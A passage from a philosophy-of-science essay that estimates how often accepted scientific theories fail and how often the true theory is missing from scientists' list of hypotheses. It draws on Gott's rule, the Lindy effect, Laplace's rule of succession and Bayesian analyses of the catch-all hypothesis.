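The definition of failure matters just as much. Ioannidis's sample gives a failure rate of 16%, or 31% if weakened results count as failures. Leaving out the studies that nobody checked raises these figures to 21% and 41%. Anyone using such a rate should first decide which kind of failure matters. Exaggerated benefits matter to a doctor choosing a treatment, but they matter much less to a philosopher asking whether an effect exists at all.

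### From findings to theories

Fahrbach mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz to project the average lifetime of a field's past theories onto its present one. Most fields have had too few theories for a good average. The half-life of findings may not be a reliable substitute, because findings can be overturned without the theory being replaced, or the reverse.

A well-tested theory usually has many findings behind it. Suppose five independent findings support a theory, each has a 16% chance of being wrong, and any one of them would be enough to establish it. The chance that at least one is wrong is 58%, but the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 10,000. Scientists could therefore retract findings often without undermining their theories.

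This calculation works only if the findings are independent, and often they are not. All three of the famous studies that supported vitamin E turned out to be wrong. If each had an independent 16% risk of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. In two of them, people had decided for themselves whether to take the vitamin. If those who took it also had healthier habits, both studies would have been wrong for the same reason.

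A theory can also survive the failure of a finding that contradicts it. In 2011 physicists announced evidence that neutrinos travel faster than light. The result was six standard deviations from what relativity allows and would have been a serious problem for the theory, but physicists soon traced it to faults in the equipment, including a loose cable. In Bailey's data, one laboratory reported a water sample's radioactivity as 139,352 units, give or take less than one, when the true value was about 31, an error that had no bearing on any theory of radioactivity.

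It matters more for the pessimistic induction that a theory can fail even when the findings that supported it were correct. Arago's bright spot still appears in the shadow of a disc, and Paschen's measurements of helium remained correct after physicists gave up Sommerfeld's orbits. Replicating these results would not have exposed the mistakes in the theories they supported, so a field could have the wrong theory even if every experiment in it replicated.

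Most medical reversals don't involve a missing hypothesis. When researchers test a treatment, they already consider the possibility that it doesn't work. A reversal means that they first preferred the wrong hypothesis among those they were considering. The rate of reversals is therefore poor evidence about how often the right hypothesis was missing.

It is much more useful for judging how far to trust the evidence for or against a theory. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is certain if theory A is true and has a 1% chance if theory B is true. The result then seems to favor A by 100 to 1. But suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the experiment, and that a faulty experiment gives this result half the time whichever theory is true. The probability of the result is now

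- on A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- on B: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

The result favors A by only about 16 to 1. Even if B made the result impossible in a sound experiment, the ratio would be 19 to 1. No single experiment with a 10% chance of being faulty in this way could give stronger evidence against a rival theory. Independent replications would help, but analyzing the same data more precisely would not.

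The rate at which published findings are overturned matters most for narrow hypotheses that depend on one or two studies, such as the claim that a particular drug prevents heart attacks. Such a hypothesis is nearly the same as the finding that supports it, so the failure rate of similar findings is a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance that it is wrong. The theory of evolution, by contrast, has so many kinds of evidence behind it that the failure rate of single studies is almost no help in estimating the chance that the theory is wrong.

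Measurements of physical quantities come closest to showing how often researchers overlook a possibility. To work out a margin of error, physicists list everything they think could have affected the result. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, they spent years measuring the mass of the Z boson without suspecting that electric current leaking from the local railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. The leaking current was missing from their list of possible errors, just as a true theory can be missing from a list of hypotheses.

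Surprises in measurement are therefore some evidence that experts' lists tend to be incomplete. They do not give a rate for missing theories, because many surprises come from ordinary mistakes or from known sources of error that were larger than expected. Overlooked errors may also be easier to discover than overlooked theories. Physicists found the effect of the trains after better monitoring showed unexplained changes in the magnetic field, but a missing theory may predict the same results as the accepted one in every experiment done so far.

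## What a theory's age says about how long it will last

Few fields have had enough theories for anyone to measure how long one usually lasts. But we nearly always know how old the current theory is, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that uses only something's age to forecast how much longer it will last.

### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) reasoned from the Copernican principle, the idea that we should not assume we are in a special position. If the moment when you observe a thing is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and its end.

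Call the thing's present age t, and let f be the fraction of its total life that has passed. On Gott's assumption, f is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. If f is 1/40, the remaining life is 39 times as long as the past. If f is 39/40, the remaining life is 1/39 of the past. So, with 95% probability,

t ÷ 39 < remaining life < 39 × t

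The chance of lasting more than another y years follows in the same way. The total life is longer than t + y only if f is less than t ÷ (t + y), so

P(remaining life > y) = t ÷ (t + y)

Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915, so it is 111 years old in 2026. The rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting between about 3 and 4,300 more years, and a 53% chance (111/211) of lasting another century. A two-year-old theory would have only a 2% chance of lasting another century.

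Gott thought of the method in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. He also made forecasts for the 44 New York plays that were running on the day his paper appeared. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. Gott's *Space Longevity* gives a success rate of 94.55% for forecasts about the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, with one case undecided.

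### Right on average, wrong about individual cases

These successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule should do well on a sample taken at a random date, however long the things in it last.

Suppose new theories appear at a steady rate and each lasts exactly 200 years, a literal version of Newton-Smith's time limit. At any date, about half of the surviving theories will be less than 100 years old, so the forecast "it will last at least as long again" will be right for about half of them. But a theory aged 60 is certain to reach 120, and one aged 150 cannot reach 300. Under Gott's rule, general relativity would have a 56% chance of lasting past its 200th year, when the true chance would be zero.

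Ord describes such forecasts as well calibrated but not necessarily accurate. If you estimated once a year that each person's remaining life would equal their present age, half of your estimates would be too high and half too low. Most would be far off, since you would predict that newborns will die at once and 80-year-olds will reach 160.

Once you know a thing's age, the random moment no longer matters. If S(t) is the share of such things that last longer than t, the chance that one of age t will last more than another y years is

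S(t + y) ÷ S(t)

This agrees with Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at 2-to-1 odds in Gott's favor. By his own rule, Gott would have expected to win $3,000, but Caves would have won all six bets. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list.

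Gott was right about a dog picked at random. But anyone who wonders how long general relativity will last already knows its age, so they are in the same position as someone betting on a particular dog they know is old.

### When is the present a random moment?

Gott warned that a wedding guest should not use the rule to announce, one minute after the vows, that the marriage probably has less than 39 minutes left, because the guest was invited to see its beginning. Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* explains this as a selection effect. The guest would have seen the first minute whether the marriage was going to last a week or fifty years, so seeing it is no evidence about the marriage's length.

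People often notice a theory because it is new, and Gott's rule then tends to underestimate how much longer it will last. They may notice an old theory because an experiment has just contradicted it, in which case the rule tends to overestimate how much longer it will last.

Even without such effects, the Copernican principle does not determine how to measure a theory's lifetime when we assume that we are at a random point in it. Fahrbach, for example, would measure the history of science by the work scientists have done. If that work doubles every 20 years, about 98% of it dates from after 1915. If we are at a random point in the work done during general relativity's lifetime, rather than in its years, the theory has an even chance of surviving until scientists have done as much work again, which would take only about 20 years. If growth continued, its chance of lasting another century would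 be 3%, compared with 53% when we count years.

### What to assume when you know only the age

Gott later endorsed a version of his rule based on Bayes' theorem. Its prior for the total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, which makes a lifetime of 10 to 100 years as probable as one of 100 to 1,000 years. The longer the lifetime, the less likely you are to come across the thing at age t, which contributes another factor of 1/T. The posterior is therefore proportional to 1/T² for lifetimes longer than t. Adding up the probability of every lifetime longer than t + y gives t ÷ (t + y) again.

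Caves objects that this calculation omits a factor of T, because things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when you look. That factor cancels the second 1/T, so Gott's rule would require a prior proportional to 1/T². Monton and Kierland reply that a 1/T prior can describe just the things that exist now, in which case it already includes this correction. Either way, the rule depends on having no idea whether such things typically last for days or for millennia. Caves accepts it as the best available forecast in that situation, but thinks the situation is rare.

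Goodman's (1994) letter to *Nature*, *Future prospects discussed*, attacked the attempt to get a forecast from ignorance. A reader gives Goodman's example in a comment on *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, a blog post by the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2007). If a coin lands heads once, the same principle gives it a 2/3 chance of landing heads again. That is a bad forecast for an ordinary coin, because we know that most coins are fair. Quiggin's post makes a similar complaint about Gott's forecast for human spaceflight. Space agencies had scheduled missions years ahead, which made an early end much less likely than the rule implied.

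Monton and Kierland agree that such information should override the rule. But they disagree with the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought that someone without data on lifetimes should collect some before making a forecast. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two, one that has been shooting for a few minutes and another for years. It would be more surprising to see the second one stop just then. They call the resulting change in expectations a "Gott-like shift", in which the older thing is expected to continue for longer, though not necessarily for the time given by Gott's formula.

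This weaker claim seems reasonable for theories about which we know little more than their age. We know much more about general relativity. It has passed many precise tests, which is a reason to expect it to last longer, but it also seems to conflict with quantum theory, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Gott's rule ignores this evidence, so it would give the same 53% to an untested theory from 1915.

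### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where, according to a magazine article, people discussed how long comedians' careers would last. Nassim Taleb popularized it in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. He wrote that a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and that the same holds for other things that don't naturally wear out.

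Ord notes that people use the name for several different claims. In the broad version, remaining life simply increases with age. In the narrower versions, either the mean or the median remaining life is a fixed multiple of the age. (The median is the time by which half of the things will have ended.)

The narrow versions lead to a power law. Suppose the mean remaining life is always a times the age t. Then the area under the survival curve S beyond t is a × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and solving for S gives

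S(t) proportional to 1 ÷ t^α, where α = 1 + 1/a

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts this argument, from a 2017 paper by Iddo Eliazar, to signals from extraterrestrial technology. With any such power law, the chance that something t years old will last more than another y years is (t ÷ (t + y))^α. Gott's rule is the case where α is 1.

| α | Assumption that leads to it | Median remaining life at age 111 | Chance of another century |
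|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Robustness rises and falls at random until it drops below a threshold | 333 years | 73% |
| 1 | Median remaining life equals age | 111 years | 53% |
| 2 | Mean remaining life equals age | 46 years | 28% |

Someone can believe in the Lindy effect and still be unsure whether general relativity is more likely than not to last another century. Finding the right exponent would require data on how long theories have lasted.

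### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached almost the same forecast as Gott by a different route. He imagined a series of trials with a constant but unknown chance of failure, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally probable beforehand. After n trials without a failure, the probability of getting through the next m is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

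In Goodman's example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance of a second head after one head. If each year is a trial, the same rule gives general relativity, which has lasted 111 years, a 112/212 chance of lasting another century, which is also 53%.

Laplace assumes that a theory's risk of failure is the same every year and that we know nothing about the size of that risk. He doesn't need to assume that we are observing the theory at a random moment. Each year the theory survives is evidence that its risk was low all along, but the theory doesn't become safer as it ages. If we already knew the risk was 1% a year, we would learn nothing more from the theory's age, and its chance of lasting another century would be 37% whether it was 10 years old or 1,000.

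Complete ignorance is also a strange assumption here. Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of failure, which implies that half of newly accepted theories should fall within a year. Ord shows that the long-run pattern does not depend on this assumption. If the yearly hazard rate is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum, the forecast still approaches t ÷ (t + y) as the theory ages. But this pattern requires that the hazard rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every theory had at least a 0.5% chance of falling each year, no theory could have more than about a 61% chance of lasting another century.

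### Permanent and temporary theories

The Lindy effect can also appear in a mixed population whose members never change. Suppose that half of all accepted theories are permanent, and that 2% of the remaining temporary ones fall each year. After 50 years, all of the permanent theories and 36% of the temporary ones will still be standing. The permanent share of the survivors will be

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^50) ≈ 73%

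The average risk of replacement among surviving theories falls from 1% a year at the start to about 0.5%, although no individual theory has become more secure. This calculation requires an estimate of how many theories are permanent, but no assumption about when we happen to be looking.

| Permanent share of new theories | Permanent share of survivors after 50 years | After 111 years |
|---|---|---|
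| 50% | 73% | 90% |
| 10% | 23% | 51% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% |

Surviving for 111 years multiplies the odds that a theory is permanent by about nine, whatever the starting odds. A realist who starts with the first row and a pessimist who starts with the last can agree on this factor and still disagree about whether a theory of that age will ever be replaced.

Mixing data from different fields can also be misleading. Ord gives the example of radioactive atoms. In a mixture of isotopes, the atoms that have lasted longest tend to be the most stable kinds, so older atoms can be expected to last longer, even though age makes no difference among atoms of a single isotope. A historian who combined theories of nutrition with theories of planetary motion might similarly find that older theories are less likely to be replaced, even if age was irrelevant within each field.

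### Data on how long theories last

Park (2021) complains in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction* that pessimists predict today's theories will be replaced but don't say when, so nobody can prove them wrong. A table of how long past theories lasted, like an insurer's life table, would let them give a date. The range given by Gott's rule is hardly better than no date, since its 95% interval for when general relativity will be replaced runs from about 2029 to about 6350.

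The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed studying the fates of theories statistically, as an actuary studies deaths. Meehl (1992) was the first of three long papers on the idea, the last published in 2004, after his death. There still seems to be no life table for theories, so it is unknown whether they show the Lindy effect.

A record of how long past theories lasted would be difficult to compile, partly because it is often unclear when a theory began. Atomic theory is about 2,400 years old if it began in ancient Greece, but only 218 if it began with Dalton's book of 1808. Gott's rule would give it a 96% chance of lasting another century in the first case and 69% in the second. A theory's end can be just as hard to date. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, observed that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology tend to fade away as people lose interest, without anyone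 having confirmed or refuted them. Short-lived theories are also the easiest for historians to overlook, and leaving them out would hide the early failures that produce the Lindy effect.

Another problem with Schurz's suggestion of projecting the mean lifetime of a field's past theories onto its present one is that a single long-lived theory can dominate the mean. Physicists changed their theory of light four times in less than 120 years, so the three theories adopted and replaced in that time lasted less than 40 years on average. Adding Ptolemy's astronomy, which lasted about 1,400 years, raises the mean to as much as 380 years, although three of the four theories were replaced far sooner. The true mean is infinite if some theories are permanent or if lifetimes follow a power law with α of 1 or less. The mean of completed lifetimes would still be finite, but only because it leaves out the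 censored cases. It would be better to report the share of theories that survive for 50 or 100 years.

Data on how other kinds of knowledge age are mixed. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) examines knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. In the model that fitted best, a link's risk of going out of date rose at first, then fell over most of the range of observed lifetimes. A mixture of links with different typical lifetimes would explain this. By contrast, the conclusions about liver disease that Poynard and colleagues followed seemed to fail faster as they aged. Neither result can substitute for data on theories. Theories fall because scientists change their minds about them, whereas a database entry may go out of date because the world has changed.

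### Lasting without being true

Monton and Kierland suggest that we may expect old things to last because of what we think has preserved them so far. An Egyptian pyramid has stood for thousands of years because its builders made it sturdy, and it will still be sturdy next year. A theory could likewise last because it is true. But a false theory may also last because nobody is looking for a rival or has built the instrument that would show it is wrong.

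How strongly a theory's age supports its truth depends on how quickly scientists find mistakes. Suppose that half of all accepted theories are true and that scientists never abandon a true one. If they discover 2% of the remaining false ones each year, 90% of the theories that survive for 111 years will be true. If they hardly look for mistakes and discover only 0.2% a year, the figure is 56%, only slightly above the initial 50%. Two theories of the same age can therefore deserve very different degrees of confidence, so we also need to know how hard scientists have tried to replace each one.

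Around 1540, Ptolemy's astronomy was about 1,400 years old, and Gott's rule would have given it a 93% chance of lasting another century. Galileo saw the phases of Venus 70 years later. Until then nobody had pointed a telescope at Venus, and few astronomers had tried to devise a system in which the Earth moved.

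## From a replacement rate to a probability that the truth is unlisted

Ptolemy's astronomy was false, but the idea that would replace it, that the Earth moves around the Sun, was already about 1,800 years old in 1540. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed it in the third century BC. The failure of Ptolemy's theory therefore doesn't by itself show that the truth was missing from the list of hypotheses. A historian also has to check whether anyone had already stated the theory that replaced it.

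### The missing step

The catch-all hypothesis can be true only if the accepted theory is false. Its probability is therefore

P(catch-all) = P(accepted theory is false) × P(no listed rival is true, given that the accepted theory is false)

The first factor in the formula is the failure rate, and the second can be called the unlisted share. For the 400 textbook claims, the failure rate was 25% and the unlisted share was 60%, so the present answer was missing for 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, of the claims. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it doesn't assume that the two numbers are independent.

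The disputes about how to count theories, and about whether the growth of science makes old failures irrelevant, concern the failure rate. Settling them would not determine the unlisted share.

*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) divides the problem in much the same way. Its "The Devil You Don't Know" claim is that scientists usually replace a theory with one that nobody had conceived when they accepted the old one, and seldom with a known rival they had rejected. Together with the pessimistic induction, but not by itself, this claim implies that today's theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

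We cannot estimate the failure rate from Stanford's case histories, because they all concern theories that later biologists gave up. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to record a place that has none. For a current theory, Stanford cannot name an unconceived rival, and his opponents cannot prove that none exists. Cases like his can still help to estimate the unlisted share, because that share concerns only false theories.

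### Six replacements

The result depends on when the historian inspects the list. Someone has to state a theory before scientists can accept it, so the successor is always on the list just before a replacement. The table below shows whether the successor was on the list 30 years before each replacement and when scientists first accepted the old theory, which is the date Ruhmkorff uses.

| Old theory and its successor | An early statement of the successor | Central idea in print 30 years before the change? | Under discussion by then? | Worked out when scientists accepted the old theory? |
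|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's astronomy; the Earth orbits the Sun | Aristarchus, 3rd century BC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caloric; heat is the motion of particles | Daniel Bernoulli, 1738 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed continents; moving plates | Alfred Wegener, 1912 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blending inheritance; genes | Gregor Mendel, 1866 | Yes | No | No |
| Newton's gravity; general relativity | None before Einstein | No | No | No |
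| Classical mechanics of atoms; quantum mechanics | None before 1900 | No | No | No |

If a successor counts as listed once the idea is in print, it was missing in two of the six cases. If scientists also had to be discussing it, it was missing in three, and if it had to be a developed theory from the start, it was missing in all six. The same history could therefore give an unlisted share of 33%, 50% or 100%.

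A published hypothesis can still be unlisted, because it counts as listed only if it is under consideration. Mendel published his laws of heredity two years before Darwin published his theory of pangenesis, in which each part of the body sends particles to the reproductive cells. According to Ruhmkorff's summary of Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because of a common cause, the hereditary material, rather than because the parents' features directly produce the offspring's. Mendel's paper could have pointed biologists towards that idea, but hardly anyone took it up until 1900, so Mendel's hypothesis was unlisted.

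The other verdicts depend on what counts as the same hypothesis:

- Copernicus put the Sun near the center but kept combinations of circles. If the successor is "the Earth orbits the Sun", astronomers had it in 1543. If it includes elliptical orbits, they had to wait for Kepler in 1609.
- Bernoulli explained the pressure of a gas by the impacts of fast-moving particles, half a century before Lavoisier named caloric. He had no general theory of how heat behaves.
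- Wegener thought that continents push through the ocean floor. In the modern theory, a plate can carry both continent and ocean floor.
- The mathematician William Clifford speculated in 1870 that matter might be nothing but changing curvature of space, but he offered no theory of gravity.
- In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton described the paths of particles with the mathematics of light rays, which later helped Schrödinger find his equation. A historian who looks for surviving equations, as Poincaré did, might call this an ancestor of quantum mechanics. Hamilton did not suggest that particles behave like waves.

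Ruhmkorff counts only fully fledged theories, not bare ideas, so he does not treat the Greeks' dismissal of Democritus's atoms as a case of scientists rejecting the right theory. This standard would probably exclude Aristarchus too, because no worked-out planetary system of his survives.

There is a good reason for this rule. Rowbottom points out in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* that a theory often predicts little until someone builds a model of the situation, and that the predictive power of classical mechanics was still unclear a century after Newton. A true idea can therefore lose to a false theory because nobody has done the calculations. But excluding such ideas would mislead someone deciding how to look for the truth, because if the truth is already in print in a crude form, developing neglected ideas may work better than trying to invent new ones.

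### From 0.06 to 0.69

These six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a fair sample. Replacements become famous partly because the new theory was surprising, so the table probably overrepresents unlisted successors.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Developing a known rival is usually quicker than thinking of a new one, so scientists tend to discover their mistakes sooner when the truth is already listed. Suppose 100 accepted theories are false and the truth is listed for 50 of them. If scientists have so far replaced 40 of those 50 but only 20 of the other 50, a historian who looks at the 60 replacements will find that the truth was unlisted in 33% of them, whereas the share for all 100 false theories is 50%.

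This illustration uses a failure rate between 0.2 (the overall figure in Wray's example) and 6/7 (Laudan's guess), and an unlisted share between 0.3 and 0.8. Nobody has measured any of these numbers.

| Failure rate | Unlisted share 0.3 | Unlisted share 0.5 | Unlisted share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 6/7 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The accepted theory has a 50% chance of being true throughout the middle row. With an unlisted share of 0.3, there is a 35% chance that one of its known rivals is true and a 15% chance that the truth is unlisted. With a share of 0.8, these figures become 10% and 40%. Two people could therefore agree about how far to trust the accepted theory and still disagree about whether to reexamine its known rivals or search for new ones.

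Not every combination in the table is equally reasonable, because the historian should use the same standard of truth for both numbers. A historian who accepts that Aristarchus had already stated the modern theory should also be generous to replaced theories that got something important right, which lowers the failure rate and leads to an estimate near the top left of the table. One who insists on the details will find more failures and more unlisted successors, and will end up near the bottom right. Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.69 therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as having the truth on the list.

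### When the successor is also false

The case table treats whatever scientists accepted next as the truth. That is doubtful for general relativity, which seems to conflict with quantum theory. If another theory replaces it, the truth about gravity will have been unlisted both in 1900 and today.

Treating a false successor as the truth can distort the unlisted share. Suppose a historian examines 100 replacements and finds that the successor was already listed in 60 of them. The unlisted share appears to be 40%. But if 12 of those 60 successors are themselves false, and nobody had stated the truth in those cases, the share is 52%.

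The historian can also make the opposite mistake. When a new theory wins, the historian may record the truth as unlisted even though an old, rejected idea, such as Prout's about hydrogen, was right. Reviewing the same cases a century later would expose some of these errors, but not those that scientists still shared at that point.

### Adding the evidence for today's theory

Psillos, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory change, objects that a past failure rate ignores the evidence for today's theories. If no observation could change the odds, he says, there would be no point in looking for evidence. He also finds it odd to suppose that general relativity is as likely to fall by 2100 as the theory of crystalline spheres was in 300 BC. He recommends balancing what scientists know about a particular theory against the lessons of history, but gives no formula for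 doing so.

Bayes' rule provides a way to convert a replacement rate into a probability that the true theory is unlisted. The calculation starts from the failure rate for past theories with a comparable record, then updates only on evidence those theories lacked, to avoid counting evidence twice.

The new evidence may affect the listed rivals and the catch-all very differently. Suppose the failure rate and the unlisted share are both 0.5. The accepted theory then has a probability of 0.5, its listed rivals have 0.25 between them, and the catch-all has the other 0.25. Now the theory passes a test of a kind that none of the failed theories faced. The result had a 90% chance if the theory is true and a 5% chance if one of the listed rivals is true. The final probabilities depend on how likely the result was if the truth is unlisted.

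| Chance of the result if the truth is unlisted | Accepted theory | Listed rivals | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In every row the evidence nearly eliminates the listed rivals and makes the accepted theory more probable, as Psillos would want. But in the top row the catch-all's probability also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because some of the probability the rivals lose goes to theories nobody has stated.

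The number in the left-hand column is the hard one to estimate. Rowbottom quotes Salmon's view that it is "utterly intractable", since estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that scientists have stated. Rowbottom replies that whether a theory outperforms its known rivals has no obvious connection with whether it is close to the truth, unless there is reason to think that no serious rival is missing. He asks realists why anyone should be confident that a theory's support would survive if scientists could see all the alternatives. This challenge does not rely on projecting past failures into the future.

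History might help a little here, because a historian could ask how often false theories with unlisted successors passed equally demanding tests. Newton's mechanics passed a very demanding test when astronomers found Neptune, and Sommerfeld's formula passed another. Such cases are a reason to avoid the bottom row unless the new test is much more severe than those tests were.

The unlisted share can also cause double counting. In the top row, the listed rivals have almost no probability left, so if the accepted theory is false, there is about a 95% chance that the truth is unlisted. Multiplying by the original share of 0.5 again would restore probability to rivals that the evidence has already ruled out. If a theory's known competitors have all failed good tests, the catch-all is nearly as probable as the theory being false.

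### Whether evidence can lower the catch-all

Ruhmkorff explains in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* why lowering the catch-all's probability might be impossible. If Stanford is right that serious unconceived rivals probably exist, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against them, because nobody knows what they predict. Even finding one might not lower the catch-all's probability. Some of that probability would move to the new theory, but the discovery would also suggest that there are more to find.

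That doubt depends on Stanford being right. Ruhmkorff himself thinks scientists may eventually find evidence against the catch-all. As such evidence he mentions long stability, agreement between theories from different fields, and signs that someone would have thought of a rival if there were one, such as funding for unpopular views.

The 2011 paper gives another reason not to assume that the probability of the catch-all must stay high. If a field has only a few plausible theories, each refutation leaves fewer that could be true, so a series of past failures could be a sign that scientists are getting close to the truth.

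Scientists can sometimes rule out theories that nobody has stated. Muntean (2025) proposes that evidence bearing on one theory can eliminate unconceived alternatives to another, if those alternatives are inconsistent with the evidence. For example, geologists have found meteorites and rocks more than four billion years old, which rules out any source of solar energy that could not have lasted that long, whether or not anyone has proposed it.

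This method is only as good as the theory that supplies the constraint. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, and he used this estimate to argue against the much longer times that Darwin needed. Thomson didn't know about nuclear energy, but he did make an exception for sources of heat "now unknown to us", which was in effect a catch-all.

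### How many alternatives are there?

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, approach the catch-all by asking how many alternatives a theory has. They count only those that fit the existing data, satisfy the field's theoretical constraints and make different predictions about some set of future experiments. Versions that differ only in a detail, such as a parameter's exact value, count as one theory. Physicists, for instance, trusted the general Higgs mechanism for decades without trusting any specific model of it.

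The argument is that if scientists have searched hard for an alternative to their theory and found none, there are probably few to find, so the theory is more likely to be right. Dawid and colleagues prove that such a failed search raises a theory's probability under fairly weak assumptions. They assume that extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, or the existing theory more likely to be right, and that in some cases they make both less likely. They also assume that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and that one does not start out certain that this number is infinite.

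A failed search for alternatives to a theory can raise the probability that there are none by very little, because scientists may have failed only because the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has no alternatives and a 50% chance that it has several. If the problem is easy enough that scientists would overlook all of the alternatives only 10% of the time, a failed search raises the chance that none exist to 91%. If they would overlook them all 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 53%. Conservative funding, which worries Stanford, would have the same effect as a harder problem, because scientists are less likely to find alternatives when nobody funds the search.

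Dawid and colleagues also show that the average number of alternatives is a poor guide. Someone can be 99% sure that there are no more than ten alternatives and still have an infinite average, if the remaining 1% of the probability falls off slowly enough over larger numbers. The probability that there are no alternatives, or only a few, is more useful.

Dawid and colleagues use history to choose a starting probability, in what they call the meta-inductive argument. If theories in a research program have repeatedly made correct predictions, each probably had few alternatives, because otherwise scientists would have been unlikely to pick the right ones. Choosing at random among five equally good theories would succeed only 20% of the time, so a success rate of 75% would need explanation. Dawid and colleagues suggest using what scientists learned about those earlier theories as the prior for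 a similar new one. They leave the argument informal and call it "at best a partial justification".

This use of history resembles the pessimistic induction but can lead to the opposite result, since a field with a good record gets a low probability for the catch-all hypothesis. It also has the advantage of using successes as well as failures. But scientists may have succeeded because they choose well among many alternatives, in which case their record would not show that alternatives are scarce.

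In a later paper, *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) argues that the failed search for alternatives and the field's record are each weak evidence alone but support each other. Scientists might have found no alternatives because they lacked the ability, but that would not explain a series of successful predictions. The record is also a better guide to a new theory if the earlier successes came after a search had found no alternatives. His example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all experts trusted on such grounds before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012.

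All of these arguments concern predictions, not truth. For Dawid, a theory is viable if it agrees with all the data scientists could collect within a given range, such as up to some energy. Newton's mechanics is viable for slow-moving objects in weak gravity, to any ordinary precision. The probability that the truth is unlisted can therefore be high even if an unlisted theory is unlikely to predict better within that range.

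*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) applies a similar approach to a real dispute. Supersymmetry gives each known kind of particle a partner, and many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find some of these partners, but it has found none. Dawid and Wells include unconceived theories in their model and choose priors that reflect how well theory building has worked in the field. They conclude that a physicist who was optimistic before the collider started should now be moderately less confident but still give supersymmetry a substantial probability, and that a strong pessimist's estimate hardly changes.

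Much of that answer comes from the prior. A physicist who groups supersymmetry with the field's earlier successes can remain fairly confident in it after years of failed searches, but one who thinks it is a different kind of theory has no reason to start with the same prior.

### What missing rivals explain

The pessimistic induction is based on the failure of past successful theories but does not explain why they failed. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks unconceived alternatives explain it. If scientists' lists of candidate theories are usually incomplete, the theory they accept after eliminating the others will often be successful but false.

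Even without looking at history, we have reasons to expect lists of hypotheses to be incomplete. People can consider only a handful of possibilities at once. Magnus adds, following Thomas Kuhn, that scientists make progress by sharing a framework and working out its details, so waiting until they had surveyed every alternative would be counterproductive.

This explanation also weakens some replies to the pessimistic induction. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared the development of science to natural selection, arguing that we should expect unfit theories to fail if the surviving ones are getting better. Magnus answers that selection can only act on theories that somebody has thought of.

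If he is right about the cause, the catch-all should get a higher probability for some theories than for others in the same field. The risk is greatest when scientists accepted a theory by elimination without good reason to think their list was complete. Magnus does not think the bending of starlight by gravity depends on elimination, because astronomers have observed it near the Sun during eclipses and the Sun is a typical star. He is more cautious about gluons and dark energy.

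He also objects to treating every later theory as one that earlier scientists should have taken seriously. In 1785 all the moving objects that physicists had studied were too slow to reveal the effects of special relativity. If someone had proposed the theory then, Magnus says, physicists could reasonably have dismissed it as a skeptical fantasy. This is a fair defense of their judgement, but their list was still incomplete, because the catch-all covers every unstated theory, including those that would have seemed absurd.

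Magnus doubts that case studies will ever produce a general rate. Even if 90% of the cases historians had examined counted against realism, he would not expect the same share of the unexamined cases to do so, because scientists rely on elimination for different reasons in different fields, and the obstacles to completing their lists of hypotheses vary even more.

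## Which past sciences are a fair comparison for a young field

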